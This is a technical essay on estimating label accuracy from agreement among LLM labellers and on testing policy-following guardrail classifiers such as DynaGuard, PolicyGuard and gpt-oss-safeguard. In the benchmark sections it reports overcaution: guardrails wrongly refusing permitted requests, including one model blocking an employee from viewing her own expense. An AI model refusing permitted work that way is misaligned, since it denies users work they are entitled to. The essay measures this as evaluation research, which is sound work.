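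### Accuracy from agreement

This problem came up in medicine before it came up in machine learning. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record when the true answer isn't available. Their method starts by guessing the true answers, for example by taking the majority's. It treats the guess as correct and counts how often each observer confuses one answer with another. It then uses these error rates to calculate how probable each answer is for each patient, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

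The method's label can differ from the majority vote. Suppose three labellers are 90%, 70% and 70% accurate, and half the posts are violations. If the first labels a post a violation and the other two disagree, the odds that it is a violation are $\tfrac{0.9}{0.1}\times\left(\tfrac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^2\approx 1.65$, or a probability of 62%.

With three labellers and two verdicts, a short formula can replace the repeated steps. Write a violation as $+1$ and a permitted post as $-1$. Let $Y$ be the true label and $\lambda_i$ the label from labeller $i$, and define

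$$a_i=\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i Y]=2\times\text{accuracy}_i-1,\qquad c_{ij}=\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i\lambda_j]=2\times\text{agreement}_{ij}-1.$$

Assume that half the posts are violations, that each labeller is as accurate on violations as on permitted posts, and that the labellers err independently. Since $Y^2=1$,

$$a_i a_j=\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i Y]\;\mathbb{E}[\lambda_j Y]=\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i\lambda_j Y^2]=c_{ij}.$$

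The operator can measure $c_{ij}$ without knowing any true labels. Two labellers give one equation with two unknowns, but three labellers give three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first is

$$a_1=\sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}.$$

If every pair agrees on 82% of posts, each $c$ is 0.64, so each $a$ is 0.8 and each labeller is 90% accurate. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents a labelling system based on this calculation. The system estimated accuracies 170 times faster on average than earlier methods, which searched for them step by step.

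*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa et al., 2016) had already applied the general idea to training data. Users write labelling functions, short programs that each label some items and abstain on the rest. The forum's administrators might write one that flags any post containing a name from a list of betting sites, and another that flags phrases like "7 to 2". In the simplest version, function $i$ labels an item with probability $\beta_i$ and, when it does, is right with probability $\alpha_i$. The system finds the values that best fit how the functions overlap and conflict, then trains the student on the probability of each label rather than a single label. On tasks extracting facts from news and scientific text, this raised F1 by an average of 2.34 points over labels made by matching the text to existing databases.

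Both calculations can go wrong when violations are rare. Three labellers that never flag anything agree on every post, so the formula gives them an accuracy of 100%. If a tenth of the posts are violations, their real accuracy is 90%, and they miss every violation. Dawid and Skene's method partly corrects for this problem by estimating a separate error rate for each true answer, but it can't detect the missed violations either if none of the labellers ever flags a post.

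### Labellers that share a mistake

The assumption of independent errors is a bigger problem. Suppose three models misread the same clause of a policy and give the same wrong label to 10% of posts. On the rest, each makes independent errors 2.9% of the time. Any two of them agree on 95% of posts, so each $c$ is 0.90, and the formula gives $a=\sqrt{0.90}\approx0.95$, an accuracy of about 97%. Their real accuracy is 87%. Checking agreement between two wordings of a policy also misses errors that both wordings produce.

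Adding a good human labeller doesn't solve the problem. If the third model is replaced with a person who is right 95% of the time and doesn't share the misreading, the formula still gives the two models 97%, because they agree with each other just as often, but it gives the person only about 86%. Torrance (1994) found the same pattern in the evaluation of medical tests, where observers whose errors depend on each other look better than they are and independent observers in the same group look worse. An operator who trusted these estimates would give the least weight to the only labeller who had read the clause correctly.

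The formula also gives the same result for a good labeller and a consistently bad one, since the square root gives only the size of $a$ and not its sign. Fu and colleagues choose the sign by assuming that labellers are better than chance on average. This is reasonable over a whole dataset but may be false for the posts on which an unusual policy departs from convention. Suppose three labellers each wrongly flag 80% of the insults that the forum allows, independently of one another. Any two of them agree on 68% of the insults, the same rate as if each were right 80% of the time, so the formula gives each an accuracy of 80%.

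Ratner and colleagues let users declare which labelling functions depend on each other, for example because one usually corrects another's mistakes. Users can do this when the functions are short programs they wrote themselves, but nobody can do it for language models, because the models' shared mistakes come from training that the operator can't inspect.

### How often language models err together

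*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Pairs of more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when the models came from different companies. The 60% figure doesn't transfer directly to safety labels because, when there are only two verdicts, two wrong labels always match. The useful measure for safety labels is the correlation between errors, $\rho$, which is 0 if two models err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items.

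Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human annotators supplied the answer key. The average correlation was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that $n$ labellers are worth:

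$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

For these nine models, it gives about 2.2. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Kohli estimates that independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Rewording the prompt left the correlation almost unchanged, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Dawid and Skene's method was 70.7% accurate, slightly worse than a simple majority vote at 72.0%. The items came from a collection built to study human disagreement, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the correlation was 0.44 on a different task, choosing the better of two replies, where the nine models' majority was right 93% of the time.

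Newer models don't seem more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked several groups of models to choose the preferred reply in pairs from RewardBench, a general benchmark, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They randomised the order of the replies, so the three-labeller formula's assumption of balanced labels should roughly hold. If the models in a group all have the same error rate $q$, any two of them disagree on a share $2q(1-q)(1-\rho)$ of the pairs. The last two columns of the table follow from this expression and the formula for $a$.

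| Models | Dataset | Actual accuracy | Error correlation | Implied agreement | Accuracy the formula would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 | 84% | 91% |
| Three Gemini models | RewardBench | 87% | 0.42 | 87% | 93% |
| Three Gemini models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.32 | 69% | 81% |
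| Five small open models | RewardBench | 66% | 0.20 | 64% | 77% |
| Five small open models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.29 | 68% | 80% |

In the second row, three leading models from different companies were wrong on 29% of the pairs, but an operator who knew only how often they agreed would estimate their error rate at 9%. An underestimate this large is a concern for anyone labelling safety data.

Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If a reference label is wrong and all three models are right, the comparison counts all three as wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping up to 10% of the reference labels, which moved the correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. But the ten judges in that test were much weaker and made many mistakes of their own. When models are right 92% of the time, a few bad reference labels could account for much of the remaining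 8%. The models may also have a different idea of a good reply from the people who labelled the pairs. That would make the key a less useful measure of accuracy, but the same mismatch occurs under an unusual policy, when the models share one standard and the operator has another.

Mixing strong and weak models reduces the correlation between their errors. On RewardBench, the errors of a leading model and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. This could make a vote more accurate, but the three-labeller formula requires errors to be independent across all three pairs. An operator might get closer to independence with one large model, one small model and a keyword program, at least for a rule like the ban on naming betting sites.

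None of these studies used a written policy that contradicts common sense, so they don't measure how often models share a bias towards conventional judgments. Their results do make it unlikely that averaging labels from different developers' models would remove such a bias. Kim et al. and Hossain et al. both advise checking models against some trusted answers.

### What wrong labels teach a student

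Random errors do surprisingly little damage. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume that each label flips independently, with a probability that depends only on the true label. Let $\rho_{+}$ be the probability that a violation gets the label "no violation", and $\rho_{-}$ the probability of the opposite mistake. (These are error rates and have nothing to do with the correlation $\rho$.) A student that trains on unlimited noisy data without any correction ends up flagging a post when the true probability of a violation exceeds

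$$\frac{\tfrac12-\rho_{-}}{1-\rho_{+}-\rho_{-}}.$$

If the two rates are equal, this threshold is one half, as it is with perfect labels, so the student learns the right policy but needs more data. If the labeller misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of permitted posts, the threshold rises to $0.45/0.75=0.6$, so the student becomes somewhat too permissive.

When the rates are known, the developer can also remove this distortion during training. Let $\ell(t,y)$ be the ordinary loss for a prediction $t$ when the recorded label is $y$. The corrected loss is

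$$\tilde\ell(t,y)=\frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y)-\rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_{+}-\rho_{-}}.$$

With the rates above, a post labelled as a violation contributes $\bigl(0.95\,\ell(t,+)-0.2\,\ell(t,-)\bigr)/0.75$, and a post labelled as permitted contributes $\bigl(0.8\,\ell(t,-)-0.05\,\ell(t,+)\bigr)/0.75$. A true violation is labelled as a violation 80% of the time and as permitted 20%. Averaging the two contributions in those proportions gives exactly $\ell(t,+)$, the loss for the correct label. Some individual labels are still wrong, but the errors cancel over many posts. In one test on artificial data, Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy after flipping 40% of the labels.

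Errors that lean towards convention don't fit this model, because they depend on what the post says as well as on its true label. For any recognisable kind of post, a flexible student learns whichever label is more common. If the forum's labeller passes mild insults but flags nearly all the vicious ones, the student will learn that vicious insults are violations, which is a consistent policy but not the forum's. Much more data from the same labeller wouldn't correct this, because the student would only learn the wrong policy more precisely.

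The corrected loss can't repair this either. Suppose 900 posts are permitted, and the labeller wrongly flags the 25 that are vicious insults. The correction treats every permitted post as having the same 2.8% chance of a false flag, whether it is a vicious insult or a message of thanks. The student still learns to flag vicious insults, because they are always labelled "violation". A separate correction for each kind of post would work only if some of the labels of that kind were right, and the developer would need people to check some labels to find out how many.

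### A small human audit

The earlier figure for an audit, that finding no errors in 300 random items puts the error rate below about 1%, comes from a short calculation. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the probability of finding no errors in $n$ randomly chosen items is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% with $n=300$ gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1.0\%.$$

If auditors find no errors in a sample of $n$ labels, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is about $3/n$. The limit is higher if they find errors. With three errors in 300 labels, for example, the estimated error rate is 1% but the limit is about 2.6%. The size of the dataset hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

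However, the limit applies to the dataset as a whole. If policy and convention differ on a tenth of the forum's posts, a random sample of 300 contains about 30 such posts. Finding no errors among those 30 only shows that the error rate on such posts is below about 10%. Posts covered by rarer clauses may not appear at all. If one post in a thousand is a fraud warning from a moderator, the sample has a 74% chance of including none.

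The administrators should therefore take extra items from the clauses that defy convention, and then weight the results. If $W_h$ is the share of group $h$ in the whole dataset, and $\hat p_h$ the error rate found in that group, the overall estimate is

$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h.$$

The table compares the typical results of two audits of the same size for the labeller that gets 40% of the unconventional posts wrong and all the others right.

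| Audit of 300 posts | Errors among unconventional posts | Errors among other posts | Overall estimate | Error rate on unconventional posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 12 of 30 | 0 of 270 | 4% ± 1.1 | 40% ± 9 |
| Half from each group | 60 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 4% ± 0.4 | 40% ± 4 |

The margins are one standard error, in percentage points. In the second audit, 20% of the checked labels are wrong, but the weighted estimate is $0.1\times40\%+0.9\times0\%=4\%$. An operator who forgot the weights would overestimate the error rate by a factor of five. If the labels are good, oversampling gives a weaker guarantee for the whole dataset than 300 random items would, because finding no errors in either group of 150 only shows that each group's error rate is below about 2%.

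The administrators should group posts by content, whatever their labels. The groups could include posts that a harassment classifier flags, posts with a number pattern that might be odds, and moderators' posts that mention fraud. A program can sort the whole dataset this way, so the weights are known exactly. Auditing only the posts where a conventional harm classifier disagrees with the stored label would miss the errors that the audit is meant to find, because if the labeller followed convention, its labels would match the classifier's verdicts.

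The auditors also make mistakes. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical measurement, warn that treating one observer as free of error biases the error rates estimated for the others. If 4% of the labels are wrong and the auditors are independently wrong 5% of the time, they will dispute about 8.6% of the labels, more than twice the true error rate. A second person should review each dispute before anyone counts it as an error. An auditor who follows convention instead of the policy is more dangerous, because they will approve the labeller's worst mistakes. The forum's best auditors are the moderators who apply the policy every day. They should give their own verdicts before they see the stored labels, since reviewers of PolicyShiftBench found fewer faults when they could see the label.

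If an audit finds that 40% of insults have the wrong label, correcting only the 60 errors in the sample will barely improve the training data. The administrators should relabel all the insults with a different method, such as the formula that leaves insults out, then audit them again.

### The audit of PolicyGuardBench

PolicyGuardBench, a dataset from October 2025, combines automatic labels, selective human review and an audit. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, built it to train and test guardrails for web agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in a browser. Each of its 59,997 examples pairs a policy with a record of an agent's actions. GPT-4o drafted the policies, which are short rules such as "Do not submit a form without filling mandatory fields", and people then filtered and refined them.

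People first labelled a sample of pairs to establish guidelines. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B then labelled the pairs to imitate the human labels, with a confidence score for each. People reviewed the pairs with low confidence or inconsistent predictions. Like reviewing only the mismatches between two wordings, this uses people's time efficiently when the model's wrong labels tend to be low-confidence or inconsistent. It can't catch a misreading that the model repeats with high confidence, and a bias towards convention would probably appear that way.

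In a separate check, people relabelled 287 sampled pairs and agreed with the existing labels on 89.8% of them. Allowing for sampling error alone, the agreement rate for the whole dataset could be between about 86% and 93%. If every disagreement were a labelling error, about 6,100 of the 59,997 labels would be wrong. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to ambiguous policies or to records that need specialised knowledge to interpret. Where the policy is ambiguous, the label may not be wrong, because the policy doesn't determine a correct one. They don't report how many disagreements were missed violations and how many were false alarms, so a developer can't use the check to set the two rates in the corrected loss.

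The audit also limits what test scores on this dataset can show. PolicyGuard-4B, the student that Wen and colleagues trained, matched 90.1% of the test labels, compared with 90.5% for Llama-3.3-70B and 89.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that judged every pair correctly would score about 90%, and a student that learned to copy the labeller's mistakes could score higher. The differences between these three models are therefore very weak evidence of which one applies the policies best.

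Some of the student's apparent errors look like gaps in the rules. In a sample of 100, one common problem was confusing a click on a text box with entering text. Whether the click counts as entering text depends on what the policy's author meant.

The sample of 287 is large enough for an overall estimate but provides little information about individual policies. The dataset has 2,195 policies, so at least 1,900 had no pair in the audit. A labeller could misread one of those policies every time without affecting the 89.8%. An operator who cares about one unusual policy would learn far more from 300 checks on that policy than from 300 spread over thousands.

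## Whether the trained classifiers follow policies they have never seen

A model can score well under one policy only because that policy happens to suit it. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* tested image guardrails under five policies, and Llama Guard scored 100 under the first and 0 under three of the others. Llama Guard is a fixed-category model, so it would not be expected to adapt. A policy-following model can have the same weakness, less visibly, if the labels can be guessed from the items alone.

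DynaGuard's training data could have this problem. In one of its four plots, the user tricks the chatbot into a violation, so a student could learn that giving in to a pushy user usually means breaking some rule. The student would then do better than chance on new dialogues without reading the policy, even if the rules were new.

One way to check whether a test measures policy-following is to see how well a classifier does without the policy. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* with their own test, in which an office assistant reads a policy and a request and chooses one of seven actions, such as answering, refusing or calling a tool. On one of the test's seven parts, a simple word-based classifier that saw only the request was right 73.3% of the time, far above the 41.7% ceiling the researchers had set. A model's score on that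 part is therefore weak evidence of whether it reads policies.

### Changing the policy and watching the verdict

A more direct test changes the policy and keeps the item. The forum policy shows the main variants.

| Change to the policy | Post | Correct label before | Correct label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the rules | News that names Betlark | Violation | Violation |
| Delete rule 1, the ban on naming sites | News that names Betlark | Violation | No violation |
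| Invert rule 3, so that it forbids insults | "You're a pathetic liar" | No violation | Violation |

A student can pass all or part of each test without following the policy. If it ignores the policy, it still gives the same labels when the rules are reordered, and if it never flags anything, it is always right after a rule is deleted. The inverted permission test is harder to fake, but a conventional harm classifier still gets the second half right. The remedy is to count an item only if the student labels both versions correctly, as Song and colleagues do in their Policy Shift Score.

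Researchers can also hold out whole policies from training and test the student on them. How much this proves depends on how new the policies are. CoPE's held-out policies were variants on subjects it had trained on. DynaBench's test set shares no rules with the training set, though many of its rules are similar in kind. PolicyShiftGuard's F1 fell by about 20 points on held-out policies.

### DynaGuard's scores and where they come from

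The DynaBench test set has 543 dialogues. People wrote a short description of each interaction and how the chatbot breaks or avoids breaking the policy, and language models helped write the dialogue. A classifier that relied on matching keywords would mislabel some items. In one, the policy forbids bringing up tax-haven topics such as shell companies, and the chatbot recommends "Cayman Shells Ltd." The correct label is "no violation" because the company sells seashells.

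Hoover and colleagues report the following F1 scores in percent. The last column averages six tests of ordinary safety categories.

| Model | DynaBench | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B, reasoning first | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B, answering directly | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | 65.2 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaGuard-8B's starting model | 60.7 | 68.8 |
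| GuardReasoner-8B | 22.0 | 81.5 |
| WildGuard | 20.9 | 80.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1 | 72.1 |

The last three models handle ordinary harms about as well as DynaGuard, or somewhat worse in Llama Guard's case, but mostly fail on custom rules. DynaGuard-8B gained 12 points over its starting model, but its lead over GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, is small. Feng's team later measured 77.3% for DynaGuard-8B on the same test, so differences of a few points between studies mean little.

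DynaGuard-8B's errors cluster in a few kinds of policy: it was wrong on 73.4% of the items that require factual knowledge, 60.7% of those with multi-clause rules and 53.4% of those that require counting. It made almost no mistakes on industry-specific rules or very long inputs. These groups average only about 34 items, but the pattern suggests the model may do poorly on the forum's policy, which requires knowing that Betlark is a betting site and applying an exception to a rule.

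Hoover and colleagues also used DynaGuard-8B to check another model's answers to 541 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as formatting an answer as a bulleted list. The instructions served as the policy. DynaGuard caught 157 of the 232 failures and wrongly flagged 43 of the 309 correct answers. That is respectable for rules far from its training data, and the test labels came from a different process than the one that produced that data.

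The team trained Qwen3-4B on different data to find out what the training contributed. "With reasoning" means that some training examples included a written rationale and that a stage of reinforcement learning followed.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | DynaBench F1 | WildGuard F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 41.0 |
| 40,000 DynaBench examples, labels only | 75.9 | 53.2 |
| 40,000 DynaBench examples, with reasoning | 75.4 | 68.0 |
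| 40,000 ordinary safety examples, with reasoning | 33.3 | 79.6 |
| 40,000 examples, half from each source, with reasoning | 66.7 | 77.2 |
| 80,000 examples, half from each source, with reasoning | 71.8 | 74.5 |

On custom policies, the whole gain came from the data and none from the reasoning stage. Training on safety examples alone barely improved the model on these policies. Reasoning did help on WildGuard's ordinary harms, which the DynaBench examples don't cover.

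The rise from 26.7% to about 75% overstates what the model learned about policies, because the untrained model's main fault was flagging too little. Li and colleagues ran both models on the same test and found an accuracy of 56.9% for Qwen3-4B and 71.8% for DynaGuard-4B, a real but smaller improvement of about 15 points.

The last row of the table matches the recipe for the released models. It has the same number of DynaBench examples as the third row, plus 40,000 safety examples, but scores 3.6 points lower on DynaBench. In the safety examples, the policy restates the harm definitions that the original annotators used, so the content alone nearly always determines the label. Training on these examples may have taught the student to rely less on the rules.

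### Removing only the rule that the item breaks

Li and colleagues published their probes in May 2026 to motivate their own model, LPG. They first removed the entire policy, and F1 fell below 6% for all three models they tested because the models called nearly everything safe. So the models do need some list of rules before they flag anything.

The second probe deleted only the rules that an item broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, its reasoning version in 82%, and DynaGuard-8B in 36%. An operator who deletes a rule from DynaGuard's policy can therefore expect the model to keep enforcing it much of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that training on policy data "eroded" an ability that the general-purpose models retain.

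The comparison with Qwen3-4B is less damning than it looks, because that model flagged so few violations to begin with. Let $A$ be the accuracy and $TP$ the correctly flagged violations as a share of all items. Since the errors make up the share $1-A$,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+(1-A)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad TP=\frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F_1)}.$$

The F1 scores in the probe match those that Li and colleagues report for their altered version of DynaBench, so the formula can use the accuracies from that test. Qwen3-4B flagged less than a third of the violations, so it can't have changed its verdict on 64% of all violations. The rates most likely cover only the violations that each model had flagged. If so, multiplying a model's rate by $TP$ gives the share of items that the model judged correctly both before and after the deletion.

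| Model | Violations flagged, share of all items | Changed to "safe" | Right both times, share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6.8% | 64% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 21.5% | 82% | 17.6% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 18.4% | 36% | 6.6% |

DynaGuard is slightly ahead of Qwen3-4B on this rough measure, so the probe doesn't show that training destroyed anything. However, most of the flags that training added don't depend on the broken rule. The reasoning model flagged about as many violations as DynaGuard and tied far more of them to the right rule. The probe doesn't include Qwen3-8B, the model from which DynaGuard-8B was made, which would have been the proper baseline.

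DynaGuard's training data offers a plausible explanation. Hoover and colleagues generated dialogues for each policy, and they don't describe pairing one dialogue with two policies that give it different labels. Nothing in the training therefore penalised a student model for recognising a "violating" dialogue by its style, and the safety half of the data rewards doing so. An easy remedy would be to add a second copy of each violating dialogue, with the rules it breaks deleted from the policy and the label changed to compliant. This works only if the list of broken rules is complete.

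Another possible explanation is that some dialogues also break a remaining rule, so "violation" is still correct after the deletion. For example, a chatbot that offers a forbidden discount may also break a rule against unapproved promises. Such overlaps are likely in policies that average 14 rules, but they would have affected the reasoning model too, and it changed its verdict in 82% of cases. DynaGuard may also be stricter than the other models and flag many dialogues for reasons unrelated to any rule. Training the same model with and without the deleted-rule copies would separate these possibilities.

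The researchers' own model, LPG, is only indirect evidence about the remedy. It has 4 billion parameters and, instead of writing out its reasoning, computes ten internal vectors before giving its verdict. Nearly every example in its training had a freshly drawn and shuffled list of rules. Li and colleagues don't report how often LPG changes its verdict in the deletion probe. They tested it on the altered DynaBench, in which they shuffled half the policies and deleted the broken rules for 30% of the violations. LPG's accuracy fell from 73.9% on the original test to 72.2%, while DynaGuard-4B's fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. But the larger DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8% on the altered test, with only about two fewer correct items than LPG.

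The models ranked differently in a test that reordered the rules. On GuardSet-X, another set of policy examples, DynaGuard-8B lost 7.4 points of accuracy when the researchers shuffled the rules, the largest fall of the four models tested. Yet it gave the same verdict under different orders 86.7% of the time, compared with 79.6% for Qwen3-4B and 89.1% for the reasoning version. The researchers also cite high standard deviations as a sign that verdicts flip arbitrarily. But the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with mean $m$ is $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, and their figures match this formula, so they add no information beyond the means.

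### The same operation with and without permission

Sometimes the policy stays the same and a fact about the case decides the label, as when a moderator and a member post the same fraud warning. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, built AuthorizationPairs, a benchmark of such cases. Each of its 50 scenarios presents one operation, such as a refund, in four contexts with the same request and policy. Two of the contexts contain valid permission, and the others lack it, for example because somebody has revoked the grant. Three security experts labelled the contexts independently and agreed on 186 of 200.

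The test portion has 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests. When a guardrail gives no usable answer, the system blocks the operation.

| Guardrail | Lawful requests allowed | Forbidden requests allowed | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65 | 6 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check, using Qwen3.5-9B | 72 | 14 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 69 | 17 | 0 |
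| Nemotron | 76 | 58 | 12 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 46 | 47 | 67 |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 72 | 0 |

Two guardrails made no mistakes. Qwen3Guard, a fixed-category model that Jing and colleagues included as a control, allowed almost everything because a refund contains nothing harmful. PolicyGuard-4B, the student model from Wen's team that had matched about 90% of the labels on its own dataset, gave usable answers to 93 requests and allowed all of them. The test may be unfair to PolicyGuard-4B, which learned to judge completed records and here had to judge a proposed action. But an operator with a new policy would probably give it an equally unfamiliar task.

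A harder part of the benchmark uses 1,215 requests from two public access-control systems, whose own software supplies the labels. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1%. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b fell to 84.2%, mostly because it wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests. In one case, it refused to let an employee view an expense she had submitted because it didn't combine two rules, that submitters can edit and that editors can view. The drop may be partly because these policies are in formal notation, while gpt-oss-safeguard is designed for prose.

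A guardrail that doesn't work can also look effective because it blocks forbidden requests. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation with each verdict, it let none of the 80 forbidden requests through, but 58 were blocked only because its output was malformed. It also completed just 10 of the lawful requests. When its output was forced into a valid format, it completed 71 lawful requests and still allowed no forbidden ones. A test of whether a model can read a policy therefore has to count malformed answers separately from refusals.

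### gpt-oss-safeguard under several policies at once

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which the model receives several policies with each text. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference label for every policy.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model | 52.2% |
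| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the starting model | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, the starting model | 32.1% |

The criterion makes the scores look worse than they are. If a model is right under each policy with probability $a$, independently, it is right under all $n$ policies with probability $a^n$. A score of 46.3% would therefore correspond to 92.6% per policy with ten policies, or 85.7% with five. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies or texts it used, so we can't tell whether the three-point lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance. The gain of about 14 points over gpt-oss-120b is more impressive and suggests that training a model to apply written policies works.

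OpenAI doesn't say whether the policies in this test were absent from training. The test also uses OpenAI's own policies and reference labels that fit them, so it is weak evidence about how well the classifiers would follow unusual policies written by others. The underlying approach also relied on human annotators. OpenAI first developed it for Safety Reasoner, rewarding the model for matching the judgments of human experts.

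### Unfamiliar policies and unconventional ones

Most of these tests use policies that are unfamiliar but don't require the model to allow anything it would normally flag as harmful.

| Test | Policies |
|---|---|
| DynaBench | Mostly unfamiliar, with two unconventional categories out of 16 |
| Deletion and reordering probes | Unfamiliar |
| AuthorizationPairs | Unfamiliar |
| SafePyramid | Unfamiliar, at its hardest level in invented vocabulary |
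| OpenAI's multi-policy test | OpenAI's own safety policies |
| PolicyShiftBench | Some unconventional, such as the bank's demand for identity documents |
| SingGuard's test of active rules | Unconventional in two of its four groups |

Zhang and colleagues built SafePyramid in three levels (single rules, interdependent rules and wholly new frameworks), none of which is designed to contradict ordinary ideas of harm. DynaBench's two unconventional categories come closest to the forum policy. "Ultra Safety" items forbid language that ordinary harm categories allow, and "Anti Safety" items allow things that would usually count as harmful, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. Hoover and colleagues list DynaGuard-8B's three highest and three lowest error rates by category, but neither unconventional category is among them. The error rate on each is therefore between 1.4% and 53.4%. That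 range is too wide to be useful, and a table of all 16 rates would give the exact figures.

The clearest measurement comes from *SingGuard*, where even a model trained on edited rules missed 43% of the unconventional violations.

### Three options for an operator with a new policy

The forum's administrators could prompt a large general-purpose model with their policy, use a policy-following model, or train a small classifier on automatic labels.

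| | Large model with a prompt | Policy-following model | Small trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before first use | Write the policy and test it | Write the policy and test it | Also make thousands of labels and train |
| Delay | Often several seconds with reasoning | About 0.2 to 9 seconds, depending on size and reasoning | Lowest |
| Cost per post | Highest | Intermediate | Lowest |
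| After a policy edit | Change the text and retest | Change the text and retest | Relabel, retrain and retest |

No study compares all three on an unconventional policy. For unfamiliar policies, a strong model that reasons before answering is the safest choice. Han and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning, using the same 27-billion-parameter model in every condition. On policies like those in its training, the model was right 93.5% of the time with reasoning and 94.1% when it answered immediately with a single token. On 300 items with new policies and labels computed by a program, it was right 70.7% of the time when it answered immediately, and reasoning added 17.3 percentage points. Their model chooses an assistant's next step instead of moderating posts, but the finding probably applies to moderation too.

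Hoover and colleagues' ablation seems to contradict this, because their student did as well on unseen rules without reasoning as with it. The most likely reason is that DynaBench's test rules, though new, resemble the training rules. Han and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their model on examples aimed at two particular boundaries, which raised accuracy on those boundaries by 17.5 and 20 points. They detected no change on a third, untargeted boundary, though a gain of up to 12.6 points is within their margin of error. A student without reasoning learns the distinctions in its training data but may not learn much about drawing distinctions in general.

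That limitation matters less for a classifier that applies only one policy. OpenAI's technical report recommends considering a dedicated classifier for more complex risks, since one trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* says that classifiers trained on "thousands of examples" will probably do better. For a narrow rule, BARRED's best student models needed only a thousand examples. The labels have to be good, because the operator of a trained classifier can't correct a lean towards convention by editing a sentence of the policy.

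Reasoning can be too slow for a live chat, though a forum can hold a post for nine seconds. In Han and colleagues' setup, the typical decision took 8.9 seconds with reasoning and 85 milliseconds without. Li and colleagues measured 7 seconds for Qwen3-4B with reasoning, 0.9 for LPG and 0.2 for DynaGuard-4B.

The cost of labeling posts with a large model depends mainly on volume. At the $0.001 that Hakimi's team paid for each GPT-5.2 label, a forum with 10,000 posts a day would spend $10 a day, which is probably less than the cost of the administrators' time to build a classifier. A platform with 10 million posts a day would spend $10,000 a day. OpenAI, which runs its reasoning model at a far larger scale, has sometimes used as much as 16% of a launch's total computing power for safety reasoning.

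Policy changes are easier to make with models that read the policy than with trained classifiers. The administrators could add one sentence to the policy to let members name sites they have just blocked. They should still rerun a fixed set of test posts, since the deletion probe shows that a model can keep applying a deleted rule, and rewording alone can change verdicts. The OpenAI guide recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words), an explicit order of priority among the rules, and no hedges such as "generally" or "usually". It also warns that each additional policy in the prompt reduces accuracy somewhat. With a trained classifier, relabelling can be quick if the labels are computed from recorded facts, but the classifier still has to be retrained and retested.

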